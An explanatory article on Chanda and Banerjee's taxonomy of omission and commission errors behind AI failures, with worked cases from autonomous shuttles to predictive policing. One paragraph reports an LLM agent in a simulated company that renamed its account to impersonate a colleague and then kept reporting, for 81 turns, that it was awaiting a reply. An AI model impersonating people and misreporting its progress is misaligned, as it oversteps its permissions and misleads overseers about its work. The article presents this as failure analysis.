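# Omission and commission errors in AI systems: causes of failure at the input, processing and output stages

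## Omission errors, commission errors and the table of 28 causes

An omission error is leaving out something necessary, while a commission error is doing or adding something wrong. Both cause failures in artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and both can occur in the information a system receives, in how it processes that information, and in the actions it takes as a result.

*Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) sorts 28 causes of failure into a table of six cells, by type of error (omission or commission) and by the stage where it enters (input, processing or output). The paper illustrates nearly all of the causes with incidents that had made the news, such as a ten-year-old unlocking a phone with his own face and a robot falling down an escalator. Chanda and Banerjee intended the table to help people retrace how a failure came about and work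 out what to change afterwards.

### Ackoff's two kinds of mistake

Chanda and Banerjee borrowed their terms from the management theorist Russell Ackoff. In *It's a mistake!*, Ackoff (1994) defined an error of commission as "doing something that should not have been done" and an error of omission as "not doing something that should have been done". For example, salting the soup twice is an error of commission, while going to bed without turning off the gas is an error of omission.

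Ackoff's own examples, reproduced in Ing's *Doing, not-doing; errors of commission, errors of omission* (2019), came from business. A corporation makes an error of commission when it buys a company that then drags down its results, and an error of omission when it passes up a purchase that would have raised its value. Ackoff remarked that the two are not equally easy to identify, and this later became central to his 2006 essay *Why Few Organizations Adopt Systems Thinking*, republished by The Systems Thinker. He pointed out that Western accounting systems record only errors of commission. The accounts show a write-off after a bad acquisition but nothing after a missed one, so managers who want to avoid blame learn to do as little as possible. Ackoff still held that omissions usually matter more, though he supported this with a few corporate stories, such as Kodak's slowness to develop digital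 photography, rather than a count.

The same imbalance probably affects software, because a wrong action leaves a log entry and perhaps an angry customer, while an action the designers never provided for leaves neither.

### From training data to action

The table concerns machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Suppose a railway wants a camera to watch a level crossing and warn the signaller when somebody is on the track. The developers first collect training data, say 50,000 photographs of the crossing, each labelled "person" or "clear". They turn every photograph into features, the measurable properties the program uses, such as the brightness of each pixel or the edges between light and dark areas. In records about people or payments, a feature is usually a column, such as age, amount or postcode.

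Training then adjusts the numbers inside a model, the mathematical function that converts features into an answer, until its answers match the labels for most of the photographs. Chanda and Banerjee mainly mean neural networks. These models have very many such numbers, arranged in successive layers, and nobody can simply read a rule off them.

Once the railway installs the system, the camera acts as a sensor, a device that turns part of the physical world into data. It delivers a new picture every second. The software computes the picture's features, and the model returns a score, such as 0.83 for "person". If the score is above a threshold the developers chose, an alarm rings in the signal box.

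The input stage covers everything that feeds this system: the training photographs, the camera and its wiring, the live pictures, and signals from any connected equipment. The processing stage is the model and the surrounding code, including the threshold. The output stage covers the actions the system can take, here a single alarm, and their effects on people, other systems and the surroundings. Training data count as input even though they were used long before the system was deployed, and this classification strongly affects which code an analyst picks.

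A false negative is a real case that the system missed, such as a person on the track who sets off no alarm. A false positive is a report of something that is not there, such as an alarm set off by a flapping tarpaulin. Both terms describe wrong results, whereas omissions and commissions are causes, so an omission can lead to a false positive. This happens when the tarpaulin sets off the alarm because the developers forgot to photograph tarpaulins. Chanda and Banerjee describe a real case of this type, in which a traffic camera in eastern China reported a driver for holding a phone when he was scratching his face. They classify the cause as an input omission.

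### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, as defined in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, though many errors never reach the user. A fault is the established or suspected cause of an error. It is active while it is producing an error and dormant otherwise.

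A logic gate can show the difference between a fault, an error and a failure. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. *Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) gives the example of a gate with one input stuck at 0. The stuck input is a fault, which stays dormant as long as the correct output is 0. When both inputs should be 1, the gate outputs 0 instead of 1, which is an error. The error causes a failure only if it makes the whole system depart from its specification. At the level crossing, a training set without night-time photographs is a fault that stays dormant during the day. A score of 0.2 for a man on the track at dusk is an error. The system fails if no alarm rings in the signal box, which a second sensor could prevent by ringing the alarm in time.

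The same vocabulary is now applied to agents, which are language models that work through long tasks by choosing tools and acting step by step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory. The error was a working state in which the agent treated Turner as having received the question. The failure was that the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Renaming the account was an error of commission, and never stopping to check was an error of omission.

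Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, notes that these terms have no consistent meaning across standards, and she follows one that instead puts the error first. In that standard, an error is a wrong state or a human action that produces an incorrect result, a fault is the error's manifestation in the software, and a failure can occur when the system runs into the fault. Chanda and Banerjee use "error" in a similar sense, for things that people did or neglected while designing, developing and deploying a system. Most of the 28 causes would be faults under Avizienis and colleagues' definitions.

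### The 28 causes

Every cause has a code. The first letter is O for omission or C for commission, the second is I, P or O for input, processing or output, and a number follows. For example, OO4 is the fourth omission at the output stage.

| Code | The cause in plain words |
|---|---|
| OI1 | The developers left out a whole situation in which the system has to decide. |
| OI2 | They covered the situation but left out its finer or rarer variants. |
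| OI3 | The system lacks a channel of relevant and useful information. |
| OI4 | The system does not take in all the important information. |
| OI5 | The training data contain too few records of some groups. |
| OI6 | The world has changed since training, and the training data have become obsolete. |
| CI1 | The hardware that captures an input is deficient. |
| CI2 | Columns of data that largely repeat one another survive the step that should have thinned them out. |
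| CI3 | Irrelevant columns of data go into the system. |
| CI4 | Nothing blocks irrelevant signals from the surroundings or from connected systems. |
| CI5 | The system's results come back to it as new data and deepen a bias that it already had. |
| OP1 | The logic does not deal adequately with an important part of the input. |
| OP2 | The logic does not resolve an ambiguity in the input. |
| OP3 | The logic carries on after an error condition when it should stop at once. |
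| OP4 | The system processes too little, or too slowly. |
| CP1 | The logic concentrates on an unimportant part of the input. |
| CP2 | The logic is unsuitable for the task. |
| CP3 | An ill-conceived update or feature from the makers breaks the system's functioning. |
| CP4 | Logic that one part of the system needs is at work in another part that does not need it. |
| OO1 | The technology is not sophisticated enough for the action. |
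| OO2 | The environment changed, and nobody designed the new kind of action that it calls for. |
| OO3 | The output does not reach the right recipient, or not in time. |
| OO4 | The system lacks a relevant way of deciding what to do, such as consulting a person or another AI system. |
| CO1 | Modules of the same system interact badly and produce a faulty action. |
| CO2 | The system interacts badly with its physical surroundings. |
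| CO3 | The system interacts badly with other technology. |
| CO4 | The system interacts badly with people. |
| CO5 | After its release the system picks up biased or improper behaviour from people, websites and connected systems. |

The causes divide evenly into 14 omissions and 14 commissions, but only because of how the authors grouped the material. They say the list is probably not exhaustive. Most of the input and processing causes are defects in a part, such as a column, a sensor or a piece of logic. The output commissions are failures in the relationship between parties, each of which may have been working as its makers intended.

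Some of the codes are close in meaning. OI1 and OI2 differ only in whether a situation counts as new or as a variant of an old one. OP1 and CP1 are even closer, because a model that concentrates on the unimportant part of a picture usually neglects the important part.

### The repair test and the order rule

Most cells in the table correspond to a particular repair. In Chanda and Banerjee's account, an input omission always requires additional input, while an input commission requires a change to an existing input. Both definitions assume that the logic and the available actions are adequate. A processing commission is a flaw that only a change in the logic can fix, assuming adequate inputs and actions. An output omission requires a new mechanism for acting, assuming sound inputs and logic.

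The paper is less explicit about the two remaining cells. It attributes processing omissions to information that the logic did not use or steps that it lacks, so the repair is to make the logic use the information or to add the step. It defines output commissions by where the bad interaction happened and gives no single remedy for them. The corresponding remedy would be to restrict or redesign an action, and some of the paper's advice is of this kind, for example that Google's search box should sometimes withhold its suggestions.

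A single defect can surface at several stages. Bad data that nobody checks at the input stage passes to the model and, if it is not caught there, leads to a wrong action at the output stage. Three analysts could reasonably give this defect three different codes. To prevent this, Chanda and Banerjee adopt an order rule, which they describe as an implicit assumption of the table. An analyst considers processing errors only after ruling out input errors, and output errors only after ruling out both input and processing errors.

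Suppose the alarm at the level crossing stays silent while a man crosses the track at night. The analyst begins with the input. If the training set had no photographs taken in the dark, the code is OI2, a missing variant of a known situation, and the search ends there. If the photographs were adequate but the camera could not cope with low light, the code is CI1. If the data and camera were both sound, the analyst turns to the processing and may find that the software took four seconds over each picture, which is OP4. The analyst examines the output only if the score was right and on time. An alarm message stuck in the network would be OO3.

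Machine learning blurs the line between input and processing errors, on which the rule depends. A model's logic comes from its training data, so better examples could in principle fix many flaws in that logic, and an analyst who asks about input first will seldom reach the later questions. For example, Chanda and Banerjee code the case of the driver who scratched his face as OI4, explaining that the system missed crucial information "present in the input". That is hard to tell apart from OP1, which they describe as a case where the input would have been enough for a human to reach the right conclusion. Their proposed remedy, training the system on millions of videos of people moving, keeps the case at the input stage. Because the order of the questions favours input codes, a large number of them in a set of cases is weak evidence that bad data are the most common cause.

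Wang and colleagues met the same problem and solved it in a similar way. Their annotators disagreed in a pilot about how to classify the fault in an agent's run, so the team gave them a short decision tree. The tree classes a fault as one of specification if the task description was defective from the start and the agent could not have known. It is one of integration if the agent misread or dropped an observation it had received. It is a faulty decision only if the information was adequate and the choice was still wrong. The team also records the earliest fault whose consequences reach the final failure, much as the order rule favours the earliest stage.

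Their results give some idea of how much this preference matters. For 88 runs, they could compare the earliest fault with the step that human annotators had marked as decisive, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The earliest fault came before the decisive step in 37 of these runs, or about four in ten. A language model annotated the earliest faults, with one instance reading each run, so the exact figure deserves some caution. But the two steps differ often enough that an order rule is more than a convenient way to sort failures.

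### What falls inside the table

Chanda and Banerjee cover only systems based on machine learning. They consider only unexpected failures, or "engineering mistakes", a phrase they take from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and exclude the misuse of AI to harm people. One of their examples for CO4 blurs this boundary, because it involves users teaching Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to repeat abuse, in what the company called a coordinated effort. Presumably it qualifies because Microsoft built Tay for harmless conversation and failed to foresee hostile users.

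By their definition, a system fails when its decision runs contrary to the objectives its makers designed it for. A system that injures somebody by doing exactly what its makers wanted has therefore not failed. Khlaaf objects to this way of thinking in the AI field generally. She argues that safety engineering is concerned with harm to others, which can arise from a system's intended purpose as well as from a failed attempt to fulfil it. Avizienis and colleagues also define failure more broadly. For them, a service that meets its written specification still fails if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

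All the cases come from published material, much of it journalism, so the authors know only what a reporter found out or a company chose to disclose about each product. For causes inside commercial software, this is often very little. The authors are open about this limit. Their explanation of Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down women's applications, begins with "it is probable", and for the robot on the escalator they speculate about worn parts and an accidental push. Many of the codes in the table are therefore hypotheses about causes, even though they look precise.

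### Design flaws, implementation flaws and leaky cells

For lay readers, Chanda and Banerjee describe omission errors as roughly design flaws, such as forgetting to plan for reversing trucks, and commission errors as roughly implementation flaws, such as wiring up a poor sensor. They add that design and implementation depend on each other, and that the cells of their table are not "airtight containers" but categories meant to guide thinking.

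The shorthand is loose. Most engineers would consider CP2, unsuitable logic, and the ill-conceived features in CP3 to be design flaws. OP3, which covers programs that keep running after an error, is as good an example of sloppy implementation as any in the table.

An earlier paper by the same two authors shows how easily the classification of a case can change. *AI Failures* (Banerjee and Chanda, 2020) sorted many of the same incidents into five looser groups: omissions in design, commissions in design, misread input, weak hardware, and situations that call for moral judgement. The boy who unlocked his mother's phone came under weak hardware in 2020 and under OI2, a missing variant, in 2022. Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching tool, moved from omission to commission. It had wrongly matched photographs of senators of colour with police mugshots more often than those of their white colleagues.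 In 2020 Banerjee and Chanda suspected the "omission of parameters" on which the faces of people of colour vary. In 2022 they blamed the system's "commitment to parameters" on which those faces vary less, and filed the case as CP2. Both explanations describe the same template, because one that contains the wrong measurements also lacks the right ones. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel objects to the whole distinction on related grounds.

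### A worked case: the Las Vegas shuttle

The first example in the table is a minor but unusually well-documented incident. On 8 November 2017, a delivery truck in Las Vegas backed into a driverless shuttle bus on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, checked the manufacturer's account against recordings from onboard cameras. NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019) gives the following sequence of events.

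The shuttle, a Navya Arma with seven passengers and an attendant, turned into a street where a truck with a 38-foot trailer was reversing into an alley. Its sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it continuously. At 30 metres the shuttle began to slow down, since its programming required it to stop 3 metres short of any obstacle. At 3.1 metres, when it was barely moving, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept coming. The attendant and the passengers waved at the truck driver, who had turned to watch a pedestrian in the alley. The driver had seen the shuttle earlier and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. Eleven seconds after the shuttle stopped, the truck's right front tyre hit it, but nobody was hurt.

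The shuttle had no steering wheel or pedals. A hand-held controller, which operated the horn among other functions, was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin. The attendant told investigators that he had thought of switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. The operating company, Keolis, confirmed that this was its policy.

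Chanda and Banerjee code the collision as OI1, a situation left out, because the developers had not prepared the system for a long vehicle in reverse. The most noticeable failure in the story is that the horn did not sound, which looks like an output omission because an action is missing. Under the order rule, however, if the absence of the reversing truck from the prepared situations counts as a gap in the input, the analyst records an input error and stops before considering the horn.

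The step holds only if "input" includes the situations that the developers anticipated. If it means the data that reached the shuttle that day, the input was in order, because the truck was in view from 45 metres onwards. The analyst would then turn to the processing, where the software followed its programming and stopped the shuttle about 3 metres from the truck. The analyst could call that rule unsuitable for an obstacle moving towards the vehicle, which would be CP2. If the analyst accepts the rule, only the output stage remains as a possible source of the failure.

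The paper's proposed fixes do not settle the choice. One is to sound the horn as the truck drew near, which adds an action. The other is to forecast the truck's path better so that the shuttle stops earlier, which changes the decision. OI1 applies only if the available actions were adequate. They plausibly were if the shuttle just needed to brake sooner, but not if it needed to sound the horn, at least on the NTSB's description, which mentions the horn only as a function of the controller. The usual remedy for OI1, training on more situations, may not apply, because the NTSB describes laser sensors, cameras, a stored map and a fixed stopping distance but does not mention a model that learned from examples.

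The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver backing into the alley and expecting the shuttle to leave him enough room. A contributing cause was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. The table has no cell for the driver's actions because it classifies only what was wrong with the AI system. The attendant's situation comes close to OO4, the code for a system that cannot get human help when it needs it. After the collision, Keolis told its attendants to take the controller out of storage at the start of every trip and keep it within reach. The repair test places that remedy at the output stage, even though the order rule has already assigned the case to the input stage.

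## Input errors: missing data, faulty sensors and irrelevant signals

Eleven of the 28 causes arise at the input stage, six as omissions and five as commissions. Under the repair test, an input error is an omission if fixing it requires adding an input, and a commission if it requires changing one. For some of the best-known cases, including the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the test leads to a different classification from the one Chanda and Banerjee chose.

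### Rare situations and unrecorded variants

A situation can be missing from the training data (OI1) because it is rare. Suppose it appears in one picture out of 100,000, so that p = 1/100,000, and the developers collect N pictures at random. Each picture has a probability of 1 − p of not showing the situation, so the probability that none of them shows it is (1 − p)^N. With N = 100,000, this is about 37%, even though a collection of that size contains the situation once on average. For the 50,000 photographs of the level crossing, the probability is 61%. The railway would need about 300,000 photographs to bring it below 5%.

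Even these figures are optimistic. The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, but a camera that takes one picture a second records the same man ten times as he crosses, and those ten pictures add little more than one would. A single example is also seldom enough to train a model. Many rare situations occur in live use. If there are 1,000 of them, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, about 370 will be missing from a training set of 100,000 pictures, and roughly one new picture in 270 will show one of those missing situations.

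Chanda and Banerjee accept that no team could think up most of the odd things that happen on roads, such as the reversing truck that hit the Las Vegas shuttle. They propose that other AI systems search traffic camera footage from hundreds of cities for sudden changes of speed or direction and unusual honking, and that developers turn the incidents they find into simulations. This raises p instead of N, which has the same effect on the formula without requiring developers to label millions of extra pictures. But the search mainly finds situations to which somebody reacted, so it can miss cases such as a driver who neither braked nor honked because they never noticed a child behind a parked van.

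OI2 covers finer variants of a familiar situation. The main example is Face ID, the face-recognition lock on Apple's phones. A ten-year-old boy could unlock his mother's iPhone X after she had registered her face indoors at night, but not after she had registered it under different lighting. The familiar situation was an owner unlocking their own phone, and the variant combined a registration in poor light with a close relative who presumably looked like the owner.

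Under the repair test, the boy's case can count as either type of error. The mother solved the problem by registering her face again, which changed an existing input and would make the error a commission. Apple could have solved it by training Face ID on more night-time registrations, which would have added an input and made the error an omission. Chanda and Banerjee take the developer's view, and they also recommend a second check besides the face. A second check limits the damage from a variant nobody foresaw, provided the two checks fail independently. If a face check wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000 and a stranger guesses the passcode once in 10,000 tries, both checks fail together once in 10 million. This figure does not apply to a son who has watched his mother type the passcode.

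### Under-represented groups

Amazon's hiring tool, which marked down women's applications for software jobs, is the main example of OI5. Chanda and Banerjee suppose that the tool was trained on the CVs of Amazon's best-rated engineers. Most of these engineers were men because most of Amazon's engineers were men, and the tool came to favour words that are more common on men's CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". On this account, the larger number of men alone could produce the bias, even if no manager discriminated.

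Whether head counts alone could explain the hiring tool's bias depends on how the tool learned. Imagine a company with 800 male and 200 female engineers, where a quarter of each group has top ratings and, regardless of rating, 40% of the men and 10% of the women wrote "executed" on their CVs. The word would appear on the CVs of 34% of the top-rated engineers (85 of 250) and 34% of the rest (255 of 750). A model that compares the two rating groups would give the word no weight, but a model that scores only resemblance to top-rated engineers would reward it, and a male applicant is four times as likely to have used it. Head counts therefore explain the bias only if the tool scored resemblance alone. Otherwise the ratings, or some other difference between the men and women, must have contributed, and extra CVs from women would not necessarily have helped.

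Chanda and Banerjee also doubt that a CV can predict performance at all, because it contains nothing about the support a new employee will receive. The tool recommended plainly unsuitable people for all kinds of technical jobs, which suggests that it lacked relevant information about men as well.

Their second example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They quote Dressel and Farid's summary of a 2016 analysis by Angwin and colleagues, which examined the tool's predictions for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS was almost equally accurate for white defendants (67.0%) and Black defendants (63.8%), but it tended to make different kinds of mistakes for each group. It wrongly predicted that 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend would do so, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. It also failed to predict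 reoffending for 47.7% of the white defendants who did reoffend, compared with 28.0% of the Black defendants.

OI5 is an odd code for this case. Chanda and Banerjee attribute the bias to the far higher number of non-white people in the US correctional system, so the group the tool treats worse has many records, not too few. Collecting more would not help if the records reflect uneven policing. Whichever code applies, Chanda and Banerjee suggest moving the decision threshold until the benefit of correct predictions outweighs the harm of wrong ones, and not using AI for the task if no threshold achieves this.

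### Data that have gone out of date

Training data that were complete when the developers collected them can be inadequate a year later (OI6). Chanda and Banerjee describe fraud detectors trained on card payments and internet banking. Phone apps then made it easy for individuals to pay one another, which created new kinds of fraud that the old data did not contain.

Yu, Tan and colleagues (2024) distinguish data drift from concept drift in *A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems*. In data drift, the distribution of incoming data differs from that of the training data. In concept drift, the relationship between features and labels no longer holds. For example, a bank's fraud detection model is subject to data drift when small transfers between individuals become common. Concept drift occurs when thieves start making several small purchases instead of one large one,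 so that a small amount is no longer a sign of an honest payment. The bank can detect data drift by comparing this month's payments with last year's, but concept drift is harder to detect because it shows only after customers have reported which payments were fraudulent.

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model regularly, but Chanda and Banerjee point to a disagreement about how. If a company lets its model learn continuously, people subject to its decisions face changing rules and may suspect bad faith. If the company locks the model and releases tested versions at intervals, the model keeps making outdated decisions between releases. Yu and colleagues list outdated models among deployment faults, separately from data faults. This classification has some merit, since the original data may have been faultless and only the update missing.

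### Missing channels and the single sensor of the Boeing 737 MAX

Some systems lack a whole channel of useful information (OI3). This differs from OI4, the code for the Chinese traffic camera, where the system did not take in information that was available. Chanda and Banerjee illustrate OI3 with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. Asked how many eyes various things have, it correctly answered two for a giraffe and eight for a spider, but it also answered two for a foot and one for a blade of grass. They suggest that people don't bother to write down that grass has no eyes, so a model trained on internet text never learns it. They propose a store of obvious truths, starting with children's schoolbooks, though they expect trouble keeping out fantasy and opinion.

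The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from the answers alone, because every question presupposed that the thing had eyes and the model may just have continued the pattern. If the same model answers correctly when the question allows for "none", the information was available and the error occurred at the processing stage.

The 737 MAX is a clearer case of a missing channel, although Chanda and Banerjee code it as CI1, deficient hardware. Two of these airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Plane & Pilot's *FAA, Boeing and MCAS*. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If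 this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

Mechanics replaced the left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft the day before the crash. Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*, reported that the replacement was off by 21 degrees and that nobody noticed. With that error, a wing at a normal 5 degrees could register as 26. MCAS responded to the false reading as it would have to a real danger. A Senate Commerce Committee document quotes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, as concluding that erroneous data from a single sensor had activated MCAS and caused it to trim the aircraft nose-down.

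The sensor was faulty, so CI1 is correct but incomplete. In the redesign, Boeing connected MCAS to both of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors and added safeguards against false readings. Since this adds an input, the repair test would classify the error as an omission, OI3. Chanda and Banerjee come close to this classification when they mention the view that MCAS could also have used the artificial horizon, the airspeed and the altitude. A second sensor does not show which reading is right when the two disagree, but the disagreement is a reason for the software to stop acting.

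*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists reliance on one sensor as safety issue 1, followed by a reset that made MCAS repeat its commands and the extent of MCAS's authority over the trim. An analyst who follows the order rule would stop at the sensor and record neither the flaw in the logic (the reset) nor the flaw in the available action (the authority). The Indonesian investigators took a broader approach, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). They listed nine contributing factors, defined as anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

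MCAS was a fixed control law, a rule that engineers wrote in advance to turn measurements into movements of the aircraft's controls. It did not use machine learning. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists certification documents under the heading "MCAS Control Law", and the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves handling. Chanda and Banerjee call MCAS an AI system, but their definition covers only machine learning, so it falls outside the table. MCAS still shows that ordinary software can fail through the same input errors.

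### Columns that repeat one another or do not matter

Two columns that carry the same information in the training data can cause errors if they later differ (CI2). Suppose the right answer is always twice the room temperature, and the training data contain readings from two thermometers, a and b, that always agreed. The formulas a + b, 2a and 5a − 3b then fit the data equally well, and training could settle on any of them. If somebody later moves thermometer b to a warmer corner and the readings become 10 and 12, the three formulas give 22, 20 and 14. Developers try to prevent this by merging or dropping duplicate columns before training, but they can overlook some.

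Chanda and Banerjee give the example of a Facebook translation. In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian worker who had posted a photograph of himself next to a bulldozer, captioned "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook had translated the caption as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. The police questioned him for several hours before somebody spotted the mistake. Chanda and Banerjee later found that Google Translate turned one string of characters into "Congratulations" when they set the source language to Hebrew, and into "attack them" when they set it to Arabic.

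The case does not fit the code well. Nothing in it suggests duplicate columns, and the proposed fix is for the system to acquire more columns that establish the language first. This adds an input, so the repair test again indicates an omission.

Irrelevant columns (CI3) cause errors when they happen to match the right answer during training. If nearly every photograph of a sheep shows grass, then grass predicts the label "sheep" almost as well as the animal does. Chanda and Banerjee report that one neural network labelled empty green hillsides as sheep and labelled real sheep as cats when they stood indoors. They also cite a collection of 7,500 unedited nature photographs, in which leading image-recognition programs labelled a squirrel on its hind legs as a sea lion and a dragonfly on woven cloth as a manhole cover. A developer can delete a useless column from a table of customer records,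 but can't remove grass from photographs the same way, because the pixels that show grass in one picture show the sheep in the next. The developer instead needs to add pictures of sheep indoors and of hills without sheep.

### Data leakage

An irrelevant column usually makes a model worse, which its developers have a chance to notice, but a column that gives away the answer makes the model look better than it is. This is a form of data leakage, in which a model has access during development to information it will not have in real use. For example, a model that predicts pneumonia from hospital records will score very well if one column shows which patients received treatment for pneumonia, but that column will be empty when the hospital needs a prediction for a new patient.

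Leakage also occurs when developers don't keep their test data separate from their training data. At the level crossing, a random split might put eight of the ten nearly identical pictures of one man into the training set and two into the test set. The model would then recognise the man from training, and its test score would be a poor measure of how well it performs on strangers. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a running survey by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, also classes testing on the wrong kind of data as leakage, such as using only daytime pictures to support a claim about performance at all hours.

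The survey covers scientific papers that rely on machine learning. Its journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023), reported 294 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By the May 2024 update, there were 648 in 30 fields. For 20 of the reviews, the list also gives the number of papers checked, and together these reviews found leakage in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. This share can't be generalized to science as a whole, because reviewers probably look where they expect trouble and a single review of legal research accounts for 156 of the affected papers. Without that review, the share is 48%. The total number of affected papers is almost certainly too low. Kapoor and Narayanan call it a vast underestimate in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, because in many fields a systematic search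 finds leakage in most of the papers sampled.

Leakage can greatly affect a study's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined four papers which claimed that complex models predict civil wars better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Some of the teams had filled gaps in the training and test data together, which let information from the test set reach the model. Another had used stand-ins for the outcome as features. After these errors were corrected, the complex models performed substantively no better than logistic regression. Leakage can also go unnoticed in prominent journals. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leakage in it.

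Chanda and Banerjee's table has no separate code for leakage. A column that reveals the answer is closest to CI3, although "irrelevant" is the wrong word for such a column. Mixing test data with training data is harder to classify because it does not necessarily make the model worse. It misleads the people who decide whether to use the model, and none of the 28 causes covers a faulty test.

### Noise taken for a command

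CI4 covers signals that should not have triggered anything. The main example is an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, which started playing music at full volume after midnight in an empty flat in Germany. The police broke the lock, disconnected the speaker and fitted a new lock, which the resident had to pay for.

Nobody outside Amazon can say what set off the music. Amazon said the Echo had been activated remotely through the customer's own music-streaming app. If so, the speaker received what looked like a valid command. In their 2020 paper, Banerjee and Chanda assumed there had been no outside cue and blamed the speaker's internal logic or an update. By 2022 they suspected a stray signal from a connected system such as Spotify, or again a faulty update, which would come under CP3. A clearer example of noise comes from Portland, in the United States, where an Echo picked up a couple's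 conversation about hardwood floors and sent a recording to one of their contacts.

These errors are hard to eliminate because the device is always listening. If a smart speaker checks once a second whether somebody has addressed it, it makes 86,400 checks a day. At one error per million checks, it wakes by mistake about every 12 days, and ten million speakers do so more than 860,000 times a day in total. A stricter threshold would reduce this number, but the speakers would then ignore more real commands. Banerjee and Chanda see the same difficulty in having the device recognise its owner's voice, since the voice changes with age and illness.

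For the German case, Chanda and Banerjee propose that the Echo confirm that its microphones have picked up a human voice before it acts. This would have kept the flat quiet, but it would also block every legitimate request from a phone app.

### Feedback loops in predictive policing

In a feedback loop (CI5), a system's results return to it as new data. Chanda and Banerjee's example is PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would occur so that the police could patrol there. Officers can only record the crimes they find where they patrol. If the program treats these records as a measure of crime, it will send more officers to the places where it has already sent them.

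*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each ball stands for a recorded crime. Every day somebody draws a ball, sends the only patrol officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in.

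Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on every visit. If the first three draws are red, the urn's contents change as follows.

| Day | Red balls (A) | Black balls (B) | Chance that the officer goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 80% |

This sequence has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or one in four, and the opposite sequence, which favours B, is equally likely. So in half of all cases, one of two identical districts appears to have four times as much crime as the other after three days. If the officer finds crimes less often, the same thing happens more slowly.

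The imbalance persists. Ensign and colleagues show that the share of red balls settles at a random value from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting number of balls of each colour. With one of each, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A long record makes the result more predictable but no more accurate. The two districts of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If these were the starting balls and the districts had equal crime rates, the first district's share would end up close to 62%, its share of the old records.

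When crime rates are unequal, the outcome is more extreme. Say an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. When the urn is evenly split, the probability that the next ball added is black is 11/21, or 52%. When 60% of the balls are black, it is 62%. The probability is always somewhat higher than the current share, so the share of black balls keeps growing, and in the long run the officer goes only to B, even though the crime rates differ by just one percentage point.

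Ensign and colleagues then simulated Oakland with estimates of daily drug use as the true crime rates. The busiest district should have received 56.7% of the patrols it shared with the second busiest, but it eventually received all of them. Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because they do not depend on where the police are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the researchers' formula gives the busiest district about 60% of the patrols, which is much closer to 56.7% but still too high.

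The proposed remedy is to discard some of the records. If officers spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, the department drops 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. Equal crime rates then produce equal numbers of records, since 0.9 × 0.1 equals 0.1 × 0.9. The department can do this without access to the program's source code. Filtering the data this way moved a simulated version of PredPol towards the correct ratio, though with a lot of noise. Because the remedy changes an existing input, the result of the repair test is consistent with the code CI5.

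Chanda and Banerjee suggest occasionally sending officers to areas where the program predicts little crime. This would keep every district in the records, but the counts would remain distorted unless the department also divided the crimes found by the number of visits. Even this correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate and that residents report it at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues consider both assumptions generous.

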